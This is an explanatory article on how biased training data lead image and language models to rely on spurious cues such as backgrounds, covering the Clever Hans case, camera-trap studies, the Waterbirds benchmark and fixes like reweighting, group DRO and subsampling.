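# Biased training data, unexpected model behaviour, and training on data that match real use

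## Why a model learns the wrong cue

Machine learning means fitting a computer program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. A team that wants software to recognise sheep collects photographs, labels each one "sheep" or "no sheep", and runs a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match most of the labels. The fitted program is a model, and the labelled photographs are its training data. Deployment conditions are the inputs, equipment, users and tasks involved when people use the model after training.

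A model can do very well on the data its makers collected and then go wrong in use. Often this is because it relies on a cue that accompanied the right answer in the training data but does not elsewhere. For instance, image taggers have labelled pictures of green fields as containing sheep when there were none. The problem is old and still unsolved. Tsoy (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, calls such cues a major challenge to the reliability of deep networks, the many-layered models behind most current image and language software.

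An obvious remedy is to train the model on data that resemble the data it will handle in use. This might fix the fault, and it might also make any remaining fault easier to trace to its source. These are separate benefits, and each needs its own evidence.

### Training as a search for low average error

Standard training compares a model's answers with the labels, scores each mistake, and adjusts the model to lower the average score over all the examples. In symbols, it looks for the rule f that minimises (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where xᵢ is one of the n inputs, yᵢ is its label, and the loss is a number that grows as the answer gets worse. Researchers call this empirical risk minimisation. The formula has no term for which features should count, so the model can learn to rely on any property of the inputs that helps lower the average.

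Suppose 500 of 1,000 training photographs show sheep, nearly all of them on grass, and most of the other 500 have backgrounds other than grass. In the photographs the model is later used on, sheep are rare and grass is common.

| Invented photographs | Training | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep, on grass | 475 | 90 |
| Sheep, not on grass | 25 | 10 |
| No sheep, on grass | 50 | 540 |
| No sheep, not on grass | 450 | 360 |
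| "Grass means sheep" is right | 92.5% | 45% |

The rule "grass means sheep" is the same in both columns. In use it does worse than a coin toss, and much worse than a model that never answers "sheep", which would be right 90% of the time. Engineers normally set aside a random part of their data for testing, but that would not have revealed the problem. A random part of these 1,000 photographs has roughly the same mix of sheep and grass as the rest, so the rule would score about 92.5% there too.

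Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a small example of this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the star was at the top right or bottom left, and the moon at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to the level of guessing when the researchers removed the link between object and position. The network could have sorted the original pictures by at least three cues: the object's outline, its position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Most people would pick the outline, but nothing in the training pictures marks it as the intended cue.

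### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024), a survey of the field, bases its definitions on the task and on someone's decision about which input features are relevant to it. A correlation between the correct answer and any other feature is spurious. It becomes a shortcut when a model uses it to make decisions. Data can therefore contain many spurious correlations that a given model never uses.

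Whether grass is a spurious cue depends on what the user wants. It is spurious for a farmer who wants to count sheep, but relevant for one who wants to map pasture, in which case the sheep are the distraction. A strong correlation does not make a cue relevant, and Steinmann and colleagues count a feature as spurious even if it accompanies the answer in every example. That case is especially difficult because no example contains the cue without the answer or the answer without the cue.

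Some spurious correlations are world-induced. Sheep spend most of their time on grass, and a fair sample of all the sheep in the world would show it. Others are sampling-induced, which means they come from how someone gathered the data. The invented example has both kinds. Only 10% of the training photographs without sheep show grass, against 60% in use, as could easily happen if the collector filled the "no sheep" half with photographs of kitchens and streets. Without that distortion, grass would still be more common behind sheep than behind other things, 90% against 60%. Better collection can remove the sampling-induced part of the correlation, but a dataset that matches the world exactly will still contain the world-induced part.

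Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, instead call a feature core if the distribution of answers given that feature is the same in training and testing, and spurious if it differs. The two definitions often classify features the same way, but they can differ when training data match use. If a grass cue worked equally well in training and testing, it would be core for Ye and colleagues but still spurious for Steinmann and colleagues, since grass does not make an animal a sheep. Steinmann and colleagues' definition, which is based on intention, is probably more useful for tracing failures, because a model can depend on a cue for years before conditions change and the cue fails.

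### Clever Hans

The standard warning about getting right answers for the wrong reason predates computers. In Germany in the early 1900s, Wilhelm von Osten believed he had taught his horse, Hans, arithmetic. Hans tapped out answers with a hoof and was usually correct. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst described in *Clever Hans* (English edition 1911) how he worked out what the horse was doing.

Pfungst put large blinders on Hans and ran 102 tests. In the 56 where the horse could see the questioner, 89% of the answers were correct. In the 35 where it certainly could not, two answers (6%) were correct. The other 11 were doubtful because Hans strained to see the questioner and might have succeeded. Hans wore the blinders throughout, so discomfort could not explain the difference.

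The cue was the questioner's posture. Questioners bent slightly forward after asking, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up slightly without meaning to, and he stopped. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14 times. Pfungst also asked Hans another 21 problems without knowing the answers himself, in front of an audience that did know them, and Hans got two right.

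When Pfungst removed the cue, Hans lost his ability, and when Pfungst gave the cue for a wrong answer, Hans followed it. Evidence this strong about what a model relies on is rare. Pfungst's earlier attempts also show how a control that doesn't fully block the cue can mislead. With smaller blinders, Hans scored 24% when he could not see the questioner, 82% when he could, and 72% in the 39 of 108 tests where nobody could be sure whether he could. Von Osten counted the doubtful tests as unseen, which raises the unseen score to about 53% and makes it look as if the horse hardly needed to see the questioner.

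When von Osten himself asked the questions, his horse, Clever Hans, answered roughly 90% correctly throughout the investigation. Because von Osten knew the answers and stood in plain view, more tests under those conditions would not have shown him whether the horse was working out the answers or responding to cues from him.

### Why training settles on shortcuts

Data usually contain both relevant and spurious features, so a model could in principle use only the relevant ones. Steinmann and colleagues collect several reasons why models often don't do this.

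Models learn wrong cues because the task is loosely specified. The person who orders a sheep detector knows what a sheep is, but the labels contain only one word per photograph. The training procedure lacks the rest of that person's knowledge, such as that sheep have legs and wool and that a sheep on a beach is still a sheep, and training cannot restore it.

The most familiar explanation is that models favour simple cues. Detecting a patch of green texture takes much less computation than detecting an animal's outline from any angle and half behind a fence. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises earlier work in which models relied on easy linear features over difficult nonlinear ones, even where the nonlinear ones predicted the answer better. Geirhos and colleagues add that cross-entropy, the most common loss for classification, encourages a network to stop learning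 once it has a simple predictor. In the experiments of *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a theoretical study of how networks train, a shortcut also became easier to learn the more closely it correlated with the true label.

Simplicity cannot fully explain which cue a model learns, though. Steinmann and colleagues note that models sometimes learn shortcuts that are no easier than the relevant features. What counts as easy also depends on the model. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have sorted the stars and moons by position.

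A model can also learn the wrong cue because the right one is noisy, even if the wrong cue is no easier to learn. Suppose a detector of sheep outlines is wrong on one training photograph in ten because some animals are small, blurred or half hidden. Predicting from grass is right on 92.5% of the photographs, compared with 90% for outlines, so training to minimise average error favours grass.

Ye and colleagues work this out for a simple linear model. The core feature predicts the answer with a random error of variance c². The spurious feature is, in training, a copy of the answer with a random error of variance s². The lowest training error then comes from giving the core feature the weight

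s² / (c² + s²)

and the spurious feature the rest. Surveyors combine two measurements of unequal precision in the same way. If the variances are equal, each feature gets half the weight. If the core feature's variance is four times that of the spurious feature, the core feature gets one fifth, and using both features brings the training loss down to a fifth of what the core feature alone would give. In deployment, where the spurious feature no longer carries the answer, the model recovers only that fifth of it.

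The derivation assumes unlimited training data, so collecting more photographs of the same kind would not change the weights. Real networks are more complex than a linear model, but the conclusion fits Geirhos and colleagues' report that, in practice, shortcut opportunities rarely disappear just because a dataset grows.

Large models can also keep a shortcut by memorising the exceptions to it. In the invented example, 75 training photographs contradict the grass rule. A model with enough capacity can memorise those 75 and use grass for the other 925. It then makes no training errors but still cannot recognise a new sheep on a beach.

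An engineer also cannot expect to find the shortcut in one part of the network and remove it. Tsoy compared networks trained on clean and on skewed image data, across four architectures, and found damage throughout the network. The early layers mostly encoded spurious features, and the later layers mostly lost the features that predict the answer on clean data. Much of the work to investigate a shortcut therefore has to focus on the training data and the model's behaviour.

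### How use can differ from training

A distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs and how often it is paired with each correct answer. A distribution shift is a difference between the training and deployment distributions, and it can take several forms.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to any given input stays the same, as when a farm buys cameras that take grainy pictures at dusk. In label shift, the frequency of the answers changes; in the table, sheep go from half of the photographs to a tenth. In concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes, as would happen if the farm decided that lambs no longer count as sheep.

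Which category a case belongs to depends on what one treats as the input. If the input is the whole photograph, the relation between input and label has not changed, because a photograph of a sheep is correctly labelled "sheep" in both columns of the table. For a model that uses only grass, the relation has changed greatly, because a photograph with grass contained a sheep 90% of the time in training (475 of 525) but contains one 14% of the time in use (90 of 630).

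Because the numbers are invented, they can be changed one at a time. If only the frequency of sheep changes, to one in ten, the grass rule is still right 90.5% of the time. If only the share of the other photographs that show grass changes, from 10% to 60%, the rule is right 67.5% of the time. With both changes, it is right 45.5% of the time, and the remaining half-point drop comes from slightly fewer sheep being on grass. Making sheep rarer therefore lowers accuracy by 2 points on its own, but by 22 points once grass is common in the other photographs. Because shifts interact, there may be no single answer to how much of a failure each one caused.

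Matching means choosing or weighting training data so that their distribution resembles that of deployment. A matched set of 1,000 photographs would follow the right-hand column. The grass rule would score only 45% on this set, so training would not favour it. However, training might produce a model that never answers "sheep", which would be useless despite scoring 90%.

Balancing means giving every group the same weight in training, whatever its share in deployment. A group is a combination of answer and circumstance, such as "sheep, not on grass". If an engineer weights the four groups in the table equally, the grass rule and the never-sheep rule both score 50%. The balanced data no longer match deployment, so a project may have to choose between matching and balancing.

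External validation means testing a model on data from a place or source that supplied none of its training data. It can reveal that the model relies on a cue that holds at only one site, but it doesn't change the model.

Comparisons between sites often use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The grass rule has an AUROC of 0.925 in training and 0.65 in use, which looks better than its 45% accuracy in use. Because AUROC always compares one positive case with one negative case, a change in the frequency of sheep alone would leave it at 0.925. This is useful when a disease is common in one hospital and rare in another, but it also means that AUROC cannot reflect the harm that a change in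 frequency does by itself.

### Whether matched data make a failure easier to trace

Tracing a failure means finding which property of the training data, or which difference between those data and deployment, caused it. The claim to test is that tracing is easier when the training data resemble deployment, because such a difference is then a less likely cause. If a detector trained on pictures from a farm's own cameras still fails on that farm, the cameras are probably not the cause, and researchers can check the labels, the loss or the model itself.

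This reasoning is sound, but the engineer has to know in which respects the training data match real use. A training set can have the right share of sheep but the wrong backgrounds, and an engineer who calls it "matched" will wrongly rule out biased data as the cause of the model's unexpected behaviour.

It can also be argued that a mismatch between training data and real use helps, because it exposes the fault. Geirhos and colleagues stress that tests on data like the training data cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule, since both pass. Steinmann and colleagues describe comparing a model's performance on its original data and on shifted versions as a way to detect shortcuts. On this view, a perfect match would have hidden the fault, much as von Osten's presence hid the horse's method. The two views can both be right if finding a fault and identifying its cause are separate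 tasks. A new site might expose a fault that only retraining on matched data could trace to the training data.

Real cases would count against the claim if investigators mostly found the cause of a failure by introducing a mismatch, without using matched data. Failures that persisted after matching and stayed just as hard to explain would also count against it. A failure that disappeared after retraining on matched data would be weaker support than it seems, because a new dataset usually changes many things at once, so several causes may remain possible. The strongest support would come from cases where someone changed one property of the training data, kept the rest fixed, and checked whether the failure went away.

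## Sheep reported in empty fields and animals missed in new places

Real image-labelling software has behaved as if grass meant sheep. In March 2018 Janelle Shane, an optics researcher, described trials of such software on her blog, AI Weirdness. The Nautilus reprint, *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (2018), shows a green, treeless landscape that Microsoft Azure's image tagger had labelled "sheep". Shane zoomed in on every speck and found no sheep. The tagger made the same mistake on a second picture, which had sheep nearby but none in the frame, and on every other landscape of this type that she tried.

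Real sheep in unusual places produced the opposite error. Sheep indoors were labelled as cats, sheep on leashes as dogs, and sheep in cars as either. Sheep and goats held in someone's arms were labelled as dogs, and goats in trees as birds or possibly giraffes. Shane used a second program, NeuralTalk2, for most of the examples she gathered on Twitter, and her post doesn't say which program made which mistake.

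She inferred that the training photographs had taught the software to associate sheep with grassy scenery. This is plausible, but her informal trials could not confirm it. She did not have the training photographs, she gave no count of right and wrong answers, and she was collecting funny mistakes. Other causes could also explain why the software reported sheep in empty fields. For example, if people had written "sheep" under photographs where the animals were a few white dots on a far hillside, a model could learn to tag hillsides. The fault would then lie in the labels, so adding photographs of sheep on beaches would not fix it.

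Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) give a similar example with cows in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. A commercial image tagger from Clarifai labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but its top five labels for two pictures of cows by the sea did not include "cow". The researchers then ran an experiment to measure the effect.

### Twenty fixed cameras

In an ordinary photo collection, a photographer chooses the place, angle and light, and all three change from picture to picture. A camera trap stays in one spot and takes a picture when heat or motion triggers it. Its pictures therefore share a background, while the animals, light and vegetation vary. A second trap in the same region photographs the same species against a different background.

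Beery and colleagues randomly selected 20 camera locations in the American Southwest, with 57,868 images covering 15 classes of animal. At ten locations, they trained on images from even-numbered days, keeping 5% for validation, and tested on images from odd-numbered days. They used nine other locations only for testing and the last one to help decide when to stop training. They alternated days because splitting the data at a single date had introduced seasonal changes in vegetation and animals, which would have made the comparison between locations less clear.

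The classifier was Inception-v3, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On whole images containing an animal, it misclassified 19.06% of those from seen locations and 41.04% of those from unseen ones. When Beery and colleagues trained and tested on images cropped to the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%.

Cropping removes most of the background, and it cut the gap between seen and unseen locations from 22 percentage points to 11. But the classifier still made 2.4 times as many errors at unseen locations as at seen ones, compared with 2.2 times for whole images, so background is probably not the only cause. Some background remains in a crop, but a new location can also mean a different camera, viewing angle and lighting at night, when some of these cameras used infrared and others a white flash.

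Cropping enlarges the animal as well as removing its surroundings, so we can't conclude that background caused half of the gap. The network takes a square image 299 pixels wide, so a distant bobcat that is tiny in the whole picture fills much of a crop. Cropping more than halved the error even at the seen locations, where the backgrounds were familiar, and much of that improvement probably came from enlarging the animal.

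Beery and colleagues also considered whether the unseen locations had more of the difficult species. They found similar species frequencies in the two test sets and concluded that frequencies probably did not account for the loss. That comparison covers overall frequencies, but the mix of species at individual cameras varied a lot, which can lead a model to learn backgrounds. If one camera photographs mostly opossums, a model can often get the right answer there by recognising the rocks. This fails at a new camera even if opossums are equally common overall.

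Training on more images from the same locations helped little. Accuracy on crops from unseen locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the images from each training location, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Using ten training locations instead of two also made little difference, although the researchers expected the gap to narrow with many more than ten.

Performance dropped much less at new locations when the task was to find an animal rather than name it. Beery and colleagues trained separate detectors to draw a box around each animal and scored them by mean average precision, which is 100 for a perfect detector. The score fell from about 77 at locations seen in training to about 71 at unseen ones. When the detectors could use the most confident result from a burst of pictures, the score was about 85 at both.

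Beery and colleagues varied the location, which changed the background along with other things, so their experiment doesn't isolate the background's effect. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, may still be right that the gap arose largely because models learn to exploit the background that a fixed camera photographs repeatedly.

### What a classifier can learn from the background

To vary only the background, researchers have to separate it from the object in each picture. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, did this with nine broad ImageNet classes, including dogs, birds, insects and fish. They first trained models on pictures with the object removed. These models classified about 40–50% of pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing, and did about as well on ordinary pictures that included the object.

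This shows that backgrounds carry a lot of information about the answer, but not that a normally trained model uses it. To test this, Xiao and colleagues cut out objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from pictures of either the same class or a random class. Both sets had the same cut-and-paste flaws, so a difference in accuracy should come from whether the background suited the object. Models trained on the full ImageNet collection were 6–14 points less accurate with random backgrounds, and those trained only on pictures from the nine classes were 13–22 points less accurate.

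The study's most quoted figure is higher, but it measures a worst case. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the model answer with the background's class. Most backgrounds are far less misleading.

Xiao and colleagues also trained a model on objects with random backgrounds, so that the background no longer predicted the label. It was 17.3 percentage points more accurate on such pictures than a model trained on ordinary ones. On backgrounds alone it scored 15%, barely above guessing. This is good evidence that the ordinary model relied on backgrounds because they predicted the labels in its training data, although the new training pictures also had cut-and-paste flaws that the ordinary ones lacked.

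The repair somewhat reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs, where the background does help. Training data matched to such photographs would have preserved the shortcut.

More accurate models also tended to lose less accuracy when the background changed, which gave some reason to hope that general progress would solve the problem.

### Wildlife classifiers in 2026

Newer models have helped, but less than one might hope. Many recent wildlife classifiers start from a foundation model, a network trained on a very large and varied collection of data that others can adapt to their own tasks. One example is CLIP, which learned to match pictures with text. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) reports that a version of CLIP adapted to African camera-trap images was 84.77% accurate on African images and 16.17% accurate on Beery and colleagues' unseen American locations. The two datasets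 also contain different animals, so the drop is weak evidence about the effect of backgrounds.

In a better comparison from the same paper, Santamaria and colleagues trained several newer models on the American data and kept the 2018 split between seen and unseen locations. All the results below are for images cropped to the animal.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy, ten seen locations | Accuracy, nine unseen locations |
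|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (Beery and colleagues) | Seen locations | 91.9% | 80.4% |
| WildCLIP | Seen locations | 91.7% | 84.5% |
| CLIP with a linear classifier | Seen locations | 78.1% | 67.2% |
| CLIP, unadapted | Web images and text | 39.1% | 34.7% |
| WildCLIP | African camera traps | 41.6% | 37.5% |
| WildIng | African camera traps | 50.1% | 40.0% |

WildCLIP, a version of CLIP trained for wildlife, lost 7 points at unseen locations, whereas the 2018 network lost 11. Even this improvement is uncertain, because Santamaria and colleagues kept only pictures in which an automatic detector had found an animal, which may have removed some of the hardest ones.

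Nobody had adapted the models in the last three rows of the table to any of the 20 locations, so the "seen" locations should have been as new to them as the "unseen" ones. They still did 4–10 points worse on the nine unseen locations. Those locations may be harder, in which case some of the gap that Beery and colleagues measured in the original experiment has nothing to do with what the model saw in training. It is hard to say how much, since a few points at 40% accuracy are not equivalent to a few points at 90%.

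Researchers still treat new locations as an open problem. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), which describes a camera-trap alert system, calls for tests at unseen sites before anyone relies on a model in the field. An alternative is to train on pictures from the region or the specific camera where the model will be used. Two studies from 2026 show the benefits and limits of this approach.

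Fergus adapted an open European classifier, DeepFaune, to 28 British classes. On separately collected British photographs, the adapted model was 88.8% accurate and the latest standard DeepFaune was 56.5% accurate. Most of that difference arose because the standard model uses broader labels. For example, it labels an animal "squirrel" when a British conservation group needs to know whether it is red or grey. When Fergus accepted the broader labels, the standard model scored 91.4% and the adapted one still scored 88.8%. That difference was not statistically significant once he allowed for similarities between pictures from the same contributor. The standard model also had a newer base network. Training on local data therefore gave the model the labels British users need, but these results offer little evidence that it improved recognition.

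Fergus' work also shows that it is hard to be sure a test site is new. He found that 1,039 of his 21,640 candidate test images were exact copies of images in his archive, mostly in the training portion. He removed every sequence that contained a copy, then checked the result on a smaller set from contributors with no such overlap.

In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied individual cameras over time, testing BioCLIP 2, a foundation model for biology, at 546 camera traps. Without adaptation, the model was more than 90% accurate at 161 of them and between 50% and 80% accurate at 162. At 20 representative cameras, they then trained it on each camera's past pictures and tested it on pictures from the next period. Average accuracy fell from 75.8% to 53.2%.

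One reason is that a camera's later pictures differ from its earlier ones, as plants grow, the light changes and animals migrate. Yet when Jeon and colleagues trained on pictures from all periods at a site, which removed most of this mismatch, the simple method still did worse than the unadapted model at 214 of the 546 sites. They attributed this largely to scarce and unbalanced data. On average, the two most common species made up about 71% of a camera's images. Their tests also gave every species equal weight, so a model that learned the true frequencies at its site would score lower for favouring common animals.

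Jeon and colleagues raised the average at the 20 cameras to 82.2% by correcting for species frequency and changing only a small part of the network. Training in the same way on all periods, including pictures from the future, gave 90.4%. The remaining difference of about 8 points is a rough estimate of how much change over time lowers the average, even at a camera the model has already learned from.

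### Scene context in current image and language models

Outside wildlife work, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, repeated the cut-and-paste approach on a larger scale, with 1,137 backgrounds. They ranked each pairing of object and background by how differently a set of image classifiers represented the object's class and the class the background came from. Across 35 models, accuracy was about 9–19 points lower on the most dissimilar pairings than on the most similar. CLIP showed the same trend, so learning from text had not removed the dependence on backgrounds.

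Six representative models also identified the missing object from the background alone 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For a minority of backgrounds, more often human settings than natural ones, accuracy instead rose as the pairing became less similar.

These errors may come partly from how a model combines evidence. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and pools information from them to reach an answer. The one that Bersch and colleagues examined closely sometimes gave a wrong answer even though many patches pointed to the right object. They raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points by using the patches to re-rank the model's answers, but they measured this gain on the same images they had used to develop the method.

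Multimodal language models, which take pictures and text and reply in words, can make both of the errors that Shane collected when asked whether a photograph contains a sheep. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 such models and two object detectors, and found that they performed significantly worse when objects appeared in unexpected places or were missing from expected ones. *What's in Common?* (Ross, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) found that most models could handle objects in single images, but that even the best struggled to reason across several scenes. Models were more likely to report an absent object when similar objects were present. *What's in Common?* suggests that the models may rely on which objects appeared together in training, but this is a hypothesis, as Shane's explanation was.

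*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) measured both errors with an automated search. For each kind of object, GPT-4 proposed things that often appear with it, such as a road for a fire hydrant. A detector then ranked real photographs by how clearly each of these things was present, and the researchers asked the model being tested whether it could see the object.

On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini recognised objects in 88.0% of cases with the cue and 67.6% without it. When the object was absent, the model still reported it in 11.2% of cases with the cue and 1.4% without. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from 2026, did better but had the same weakness. It recognised objects in 96.9% of cases with the cue and 86.4% without, and reported absent objects in 6.8% of cases with the cue and 0.3% without.

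These figures are for the strongest cue the search found for each object, so an ordinary change of scene would have a smaller effect. The photographs are real, so they may also differ in other ways. For example, hydrants away from roads may tend to be smaller in the frame. The tests covered relatively small models, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for the largest current systems.

When Hosseini and colleagues told three models to focus on key details and avoid misleading background cues, all three reported absent objects more often when the cue was present. Qwen2-VL's rate rose from 9.5% to 16.4%. Asking Qwen2-VL to describe the picture first cut the rate to 4.0%, but the model then missed more objects that were present in pictures without the cue.

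The researchers also tested whether the language part of the model caused the errors. They trained simple classifiers on the output of the image-processing component and found an average gap of about 6 points between pictures with and without the cue, similar to the gap for the full Qwen2-VL model. Varying the amount and mix of the classifiers' training data changed the size of the gap, but it remained for nearly all of the objects tested.

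## Birds placed on the wrong background

Xiao and colleagues compared ordinary backgrounds with random ones. To find out how strong the link between object and background must be to mislead a model, researchers need a dataset in which they can control it. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced one called Waterbirds, which has become a standard test for methods that try to remove shortcuts.

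Each image shows a bird cut out of a photograph from a collection labelled by species and pasted onto a picture of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The model has to classify the bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Waterbirds are seabirds, such as gulls and puffins, and waterfowl, such as mallards. All other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background.

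| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, in the ordinary way. It classified every training image correctly. On test images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the group where it did worst (worst-group accuracy) was 60.0%.

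The average is high despite this problem because of how the researchers calculated it. For each kind of bird, their test set has equal numbers on land and on water, so that they could measure accuracy on the rare groups reliably. They then weighted the accuracy on each of the four groups by that group's share of the training data. The 97.3% is therefore the accuracy to expect if birds in use have the same mix of backgrounds as birds in training. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that mix, so a 40% error rate on them lowers the average by less than half a percentage point.

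### Tracing the failure to the background

In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) changed the share of birds on the unusual background while keeping the number of training images fixed. They used ResNet-18, a smaller network. The test set showed the same birds on both backgrounds.

| Training birds on the unusual background | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
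|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 98% | 84% | 83% |
| 25% | 99% | 95% | 74% | 90% |
| 5% | 99% | 78% | 46% | 91% |
| 0% | 99% | 34% | 22% | 94% |

When the training images showed half of each kind of bird on each background, the background made almost no difference to accuracy. When they showed only 5% on the unusual background, the model recognised 91% of waterbirds on water and 46% of the same birds on land. The researchers changed one property of the training data, which few investigations of real products can do, and the failure grew and shrank with it. This is strong evidence that the mix of backgrounds caused the failure.

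Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found the same pattern with ResNet-50. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9% when the backgrounds in the training images were unrelated to the type of bird, 73.8% when they matched it in 95% of images, and 38.4% when they always matched. They then tested the same three models on birds against plain grey, and all three scored about 94% in their worst group. So even the model trained without any waterbirds on land had learned what waterbirds look like. It misclassified waterbirds on land because the forest background influenced its predictions more than the bird did.

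They also trained a model only on birds against a grey background. This removed the spurious correlation between bird and background, but the model's worst-group accuracy on ordinary Waterbirds images was only 75.2%. This is probably because a model has to be trained on varied backgrounds to learn to ignore them.

### Making one distribution imitate another

An engineer who can't collect more waterbirds on land can make the existing ones count for more. Let p be a group's share of the training data, q the share that the engineer wants it to have, and L the model's average loss on that group. Ordinary training minimises the sum of p × L over all groups. Now multiply the loss of every image in a group by

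w = q / p

Each term becomes p × (q / p) × L, which is q × L. Training now minimises the model's average loss over the distribution the engineer wanted, although the images are the same. Statisticians call the multipliers q / p importance weights.

The four Waterbirds groups have equal influence when q is 1/4 for each. The 56 waterbirds on land have p = 56/4,795, so their weight, q/p, is about 21.4. The weight is about 0.34 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, 6.5 for landbirds on water, and 1.1 for waterbirds on water. One picture of a waterbird on land counts as much as about 62 pictures of landbirds on land.

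The formula fails if a group is missing from the training data, since p is then zero and there are no images to weight. It also assumes that the images within a group resemble those the model will be used on. Giving 56 birds a weight of 21.4 adds no new examples, and those 56 may not cover all the species, poses and kinds of forest that matter.

Reweighting did work on Waterbirds. When Sagawa and colleagues compared methods, tuning each one, reweighting raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 88.0% and lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 95.1%. They reweighted by drawing images from each group equally often, which on average has the same effect as multiplying each image's loss by its group's weight.

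### Why weights can stop working

That success depended on regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, for example by penalising large internal numbers or stopping training early. Once a large network classifies every training image correctly and with high confidence, all the losses are close to zero, and multiplying one by 21.4 still leaves it close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues cite experiments by Byrd and Lipton (2019), who found that importance weights had little effect on neural networks without regularisation.

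Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, tested whether larger models make the problem worse. They used the weighted loss throughout and varied only the size of the model. On Waterbirds, they trained simple classifiers on the output of a pretrained network. Worst-group error was 26.6% for a small classifier and at least 42.4% for classifiers big enough to fit all the training data, although the larger classifiers had lower average error. They also used CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which blond men are rare. The task was to recognise blond hair, and worst-group error rose from 25.6% for the smallest network to over 60% for the largest.

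In logistic regression, a simple kind of model, if the model can separate the two classes perfectly and has no regularisation, training moves towards the boundary with the widest margin between them. Giving some training examples more weight does not change that boundary, because the examples' positions determine it.

According to the 2020 study, the boundary follows the background because large models tend towards the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples. A model that uses the background in Waterbirds has 240 exceptions to memorise. If the bird were too small or unclear to classify in 10% of the images, a model that uses the bird would have about 480 exceptions, so using the background would require less memorising.

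In simulations, larger models did worse on the rare groups only when those groups were small enough and the spurious cue was clear enough compared with the relevant one. With balanced groups, larger models did better. The researchers also proved that the effect occurs in a simplified linear setting, but the proof applies only when the exceptions make up no more than one example in 2,001. In Waterbirds they make up one in 20, so the evidence there is experimental.

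### Training against the worst group

Fixed weights depend on how small a group is, which is not the same as how hard it is. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead looks for the model whose highest group loss is as low as possible:

minimise over models: max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₘ)

The version Sagawa and colleagues developed in 2019 keeps a weight for each group. At each training step, it raises the weights of groups on which the model currently has a high loss, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and updates the model using the new weights. A group the model already classifies well gradually loses influence, even if the group is small.

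The difference was largest on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs for which the model has to decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. Words such as "never" are a spurious cue for contradiction. Worst-group accuracy was 64.8% with fixed weights, 66.4% with ordinary training, and 77.7% with group DRO. With fixed weights, the model seems to have concentrated on the rarest group at the expense of the others.

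Group DRO also fails when the model fits every training image, because even the highest group loss is then near zero. With standard settings, its worst-group accuracy was 76.9% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA, where ordinary training scored the same. A much stronger penalty on large weights raised its Waterbirds score to 84.6% but lowered ordinary training's to 21.3%. Under that penalty, the model can no longer fit every image and has to make some mistakes, and mistakes on a group of 56 images hardly affect the average loss that ordinary training minimizes.

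Models usually do worse on new images than on training images, and the gap tends to be larger for small groups. The researchers therefore also added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of images in the group and C is a constant they tuned. The extra term is about eight times as large for a group of 56 images as for one of 3,498. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

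### Throwing most of the data away

A cruder method is to keep all 56 waterbirds on land, pick 56 images at random from each of the other groups, and discard the rest. This leaves only 224 of the 4,795 images, but it works in large models where weighting the images does not. Half of the remaining images have the wrong background, so a model that relies on the background no longer has fewer images to memorise.

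In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues trained a large model on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the CelebA data. Its worst-group error was 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted model trained on all the data. The two models' average errors were almost the same.

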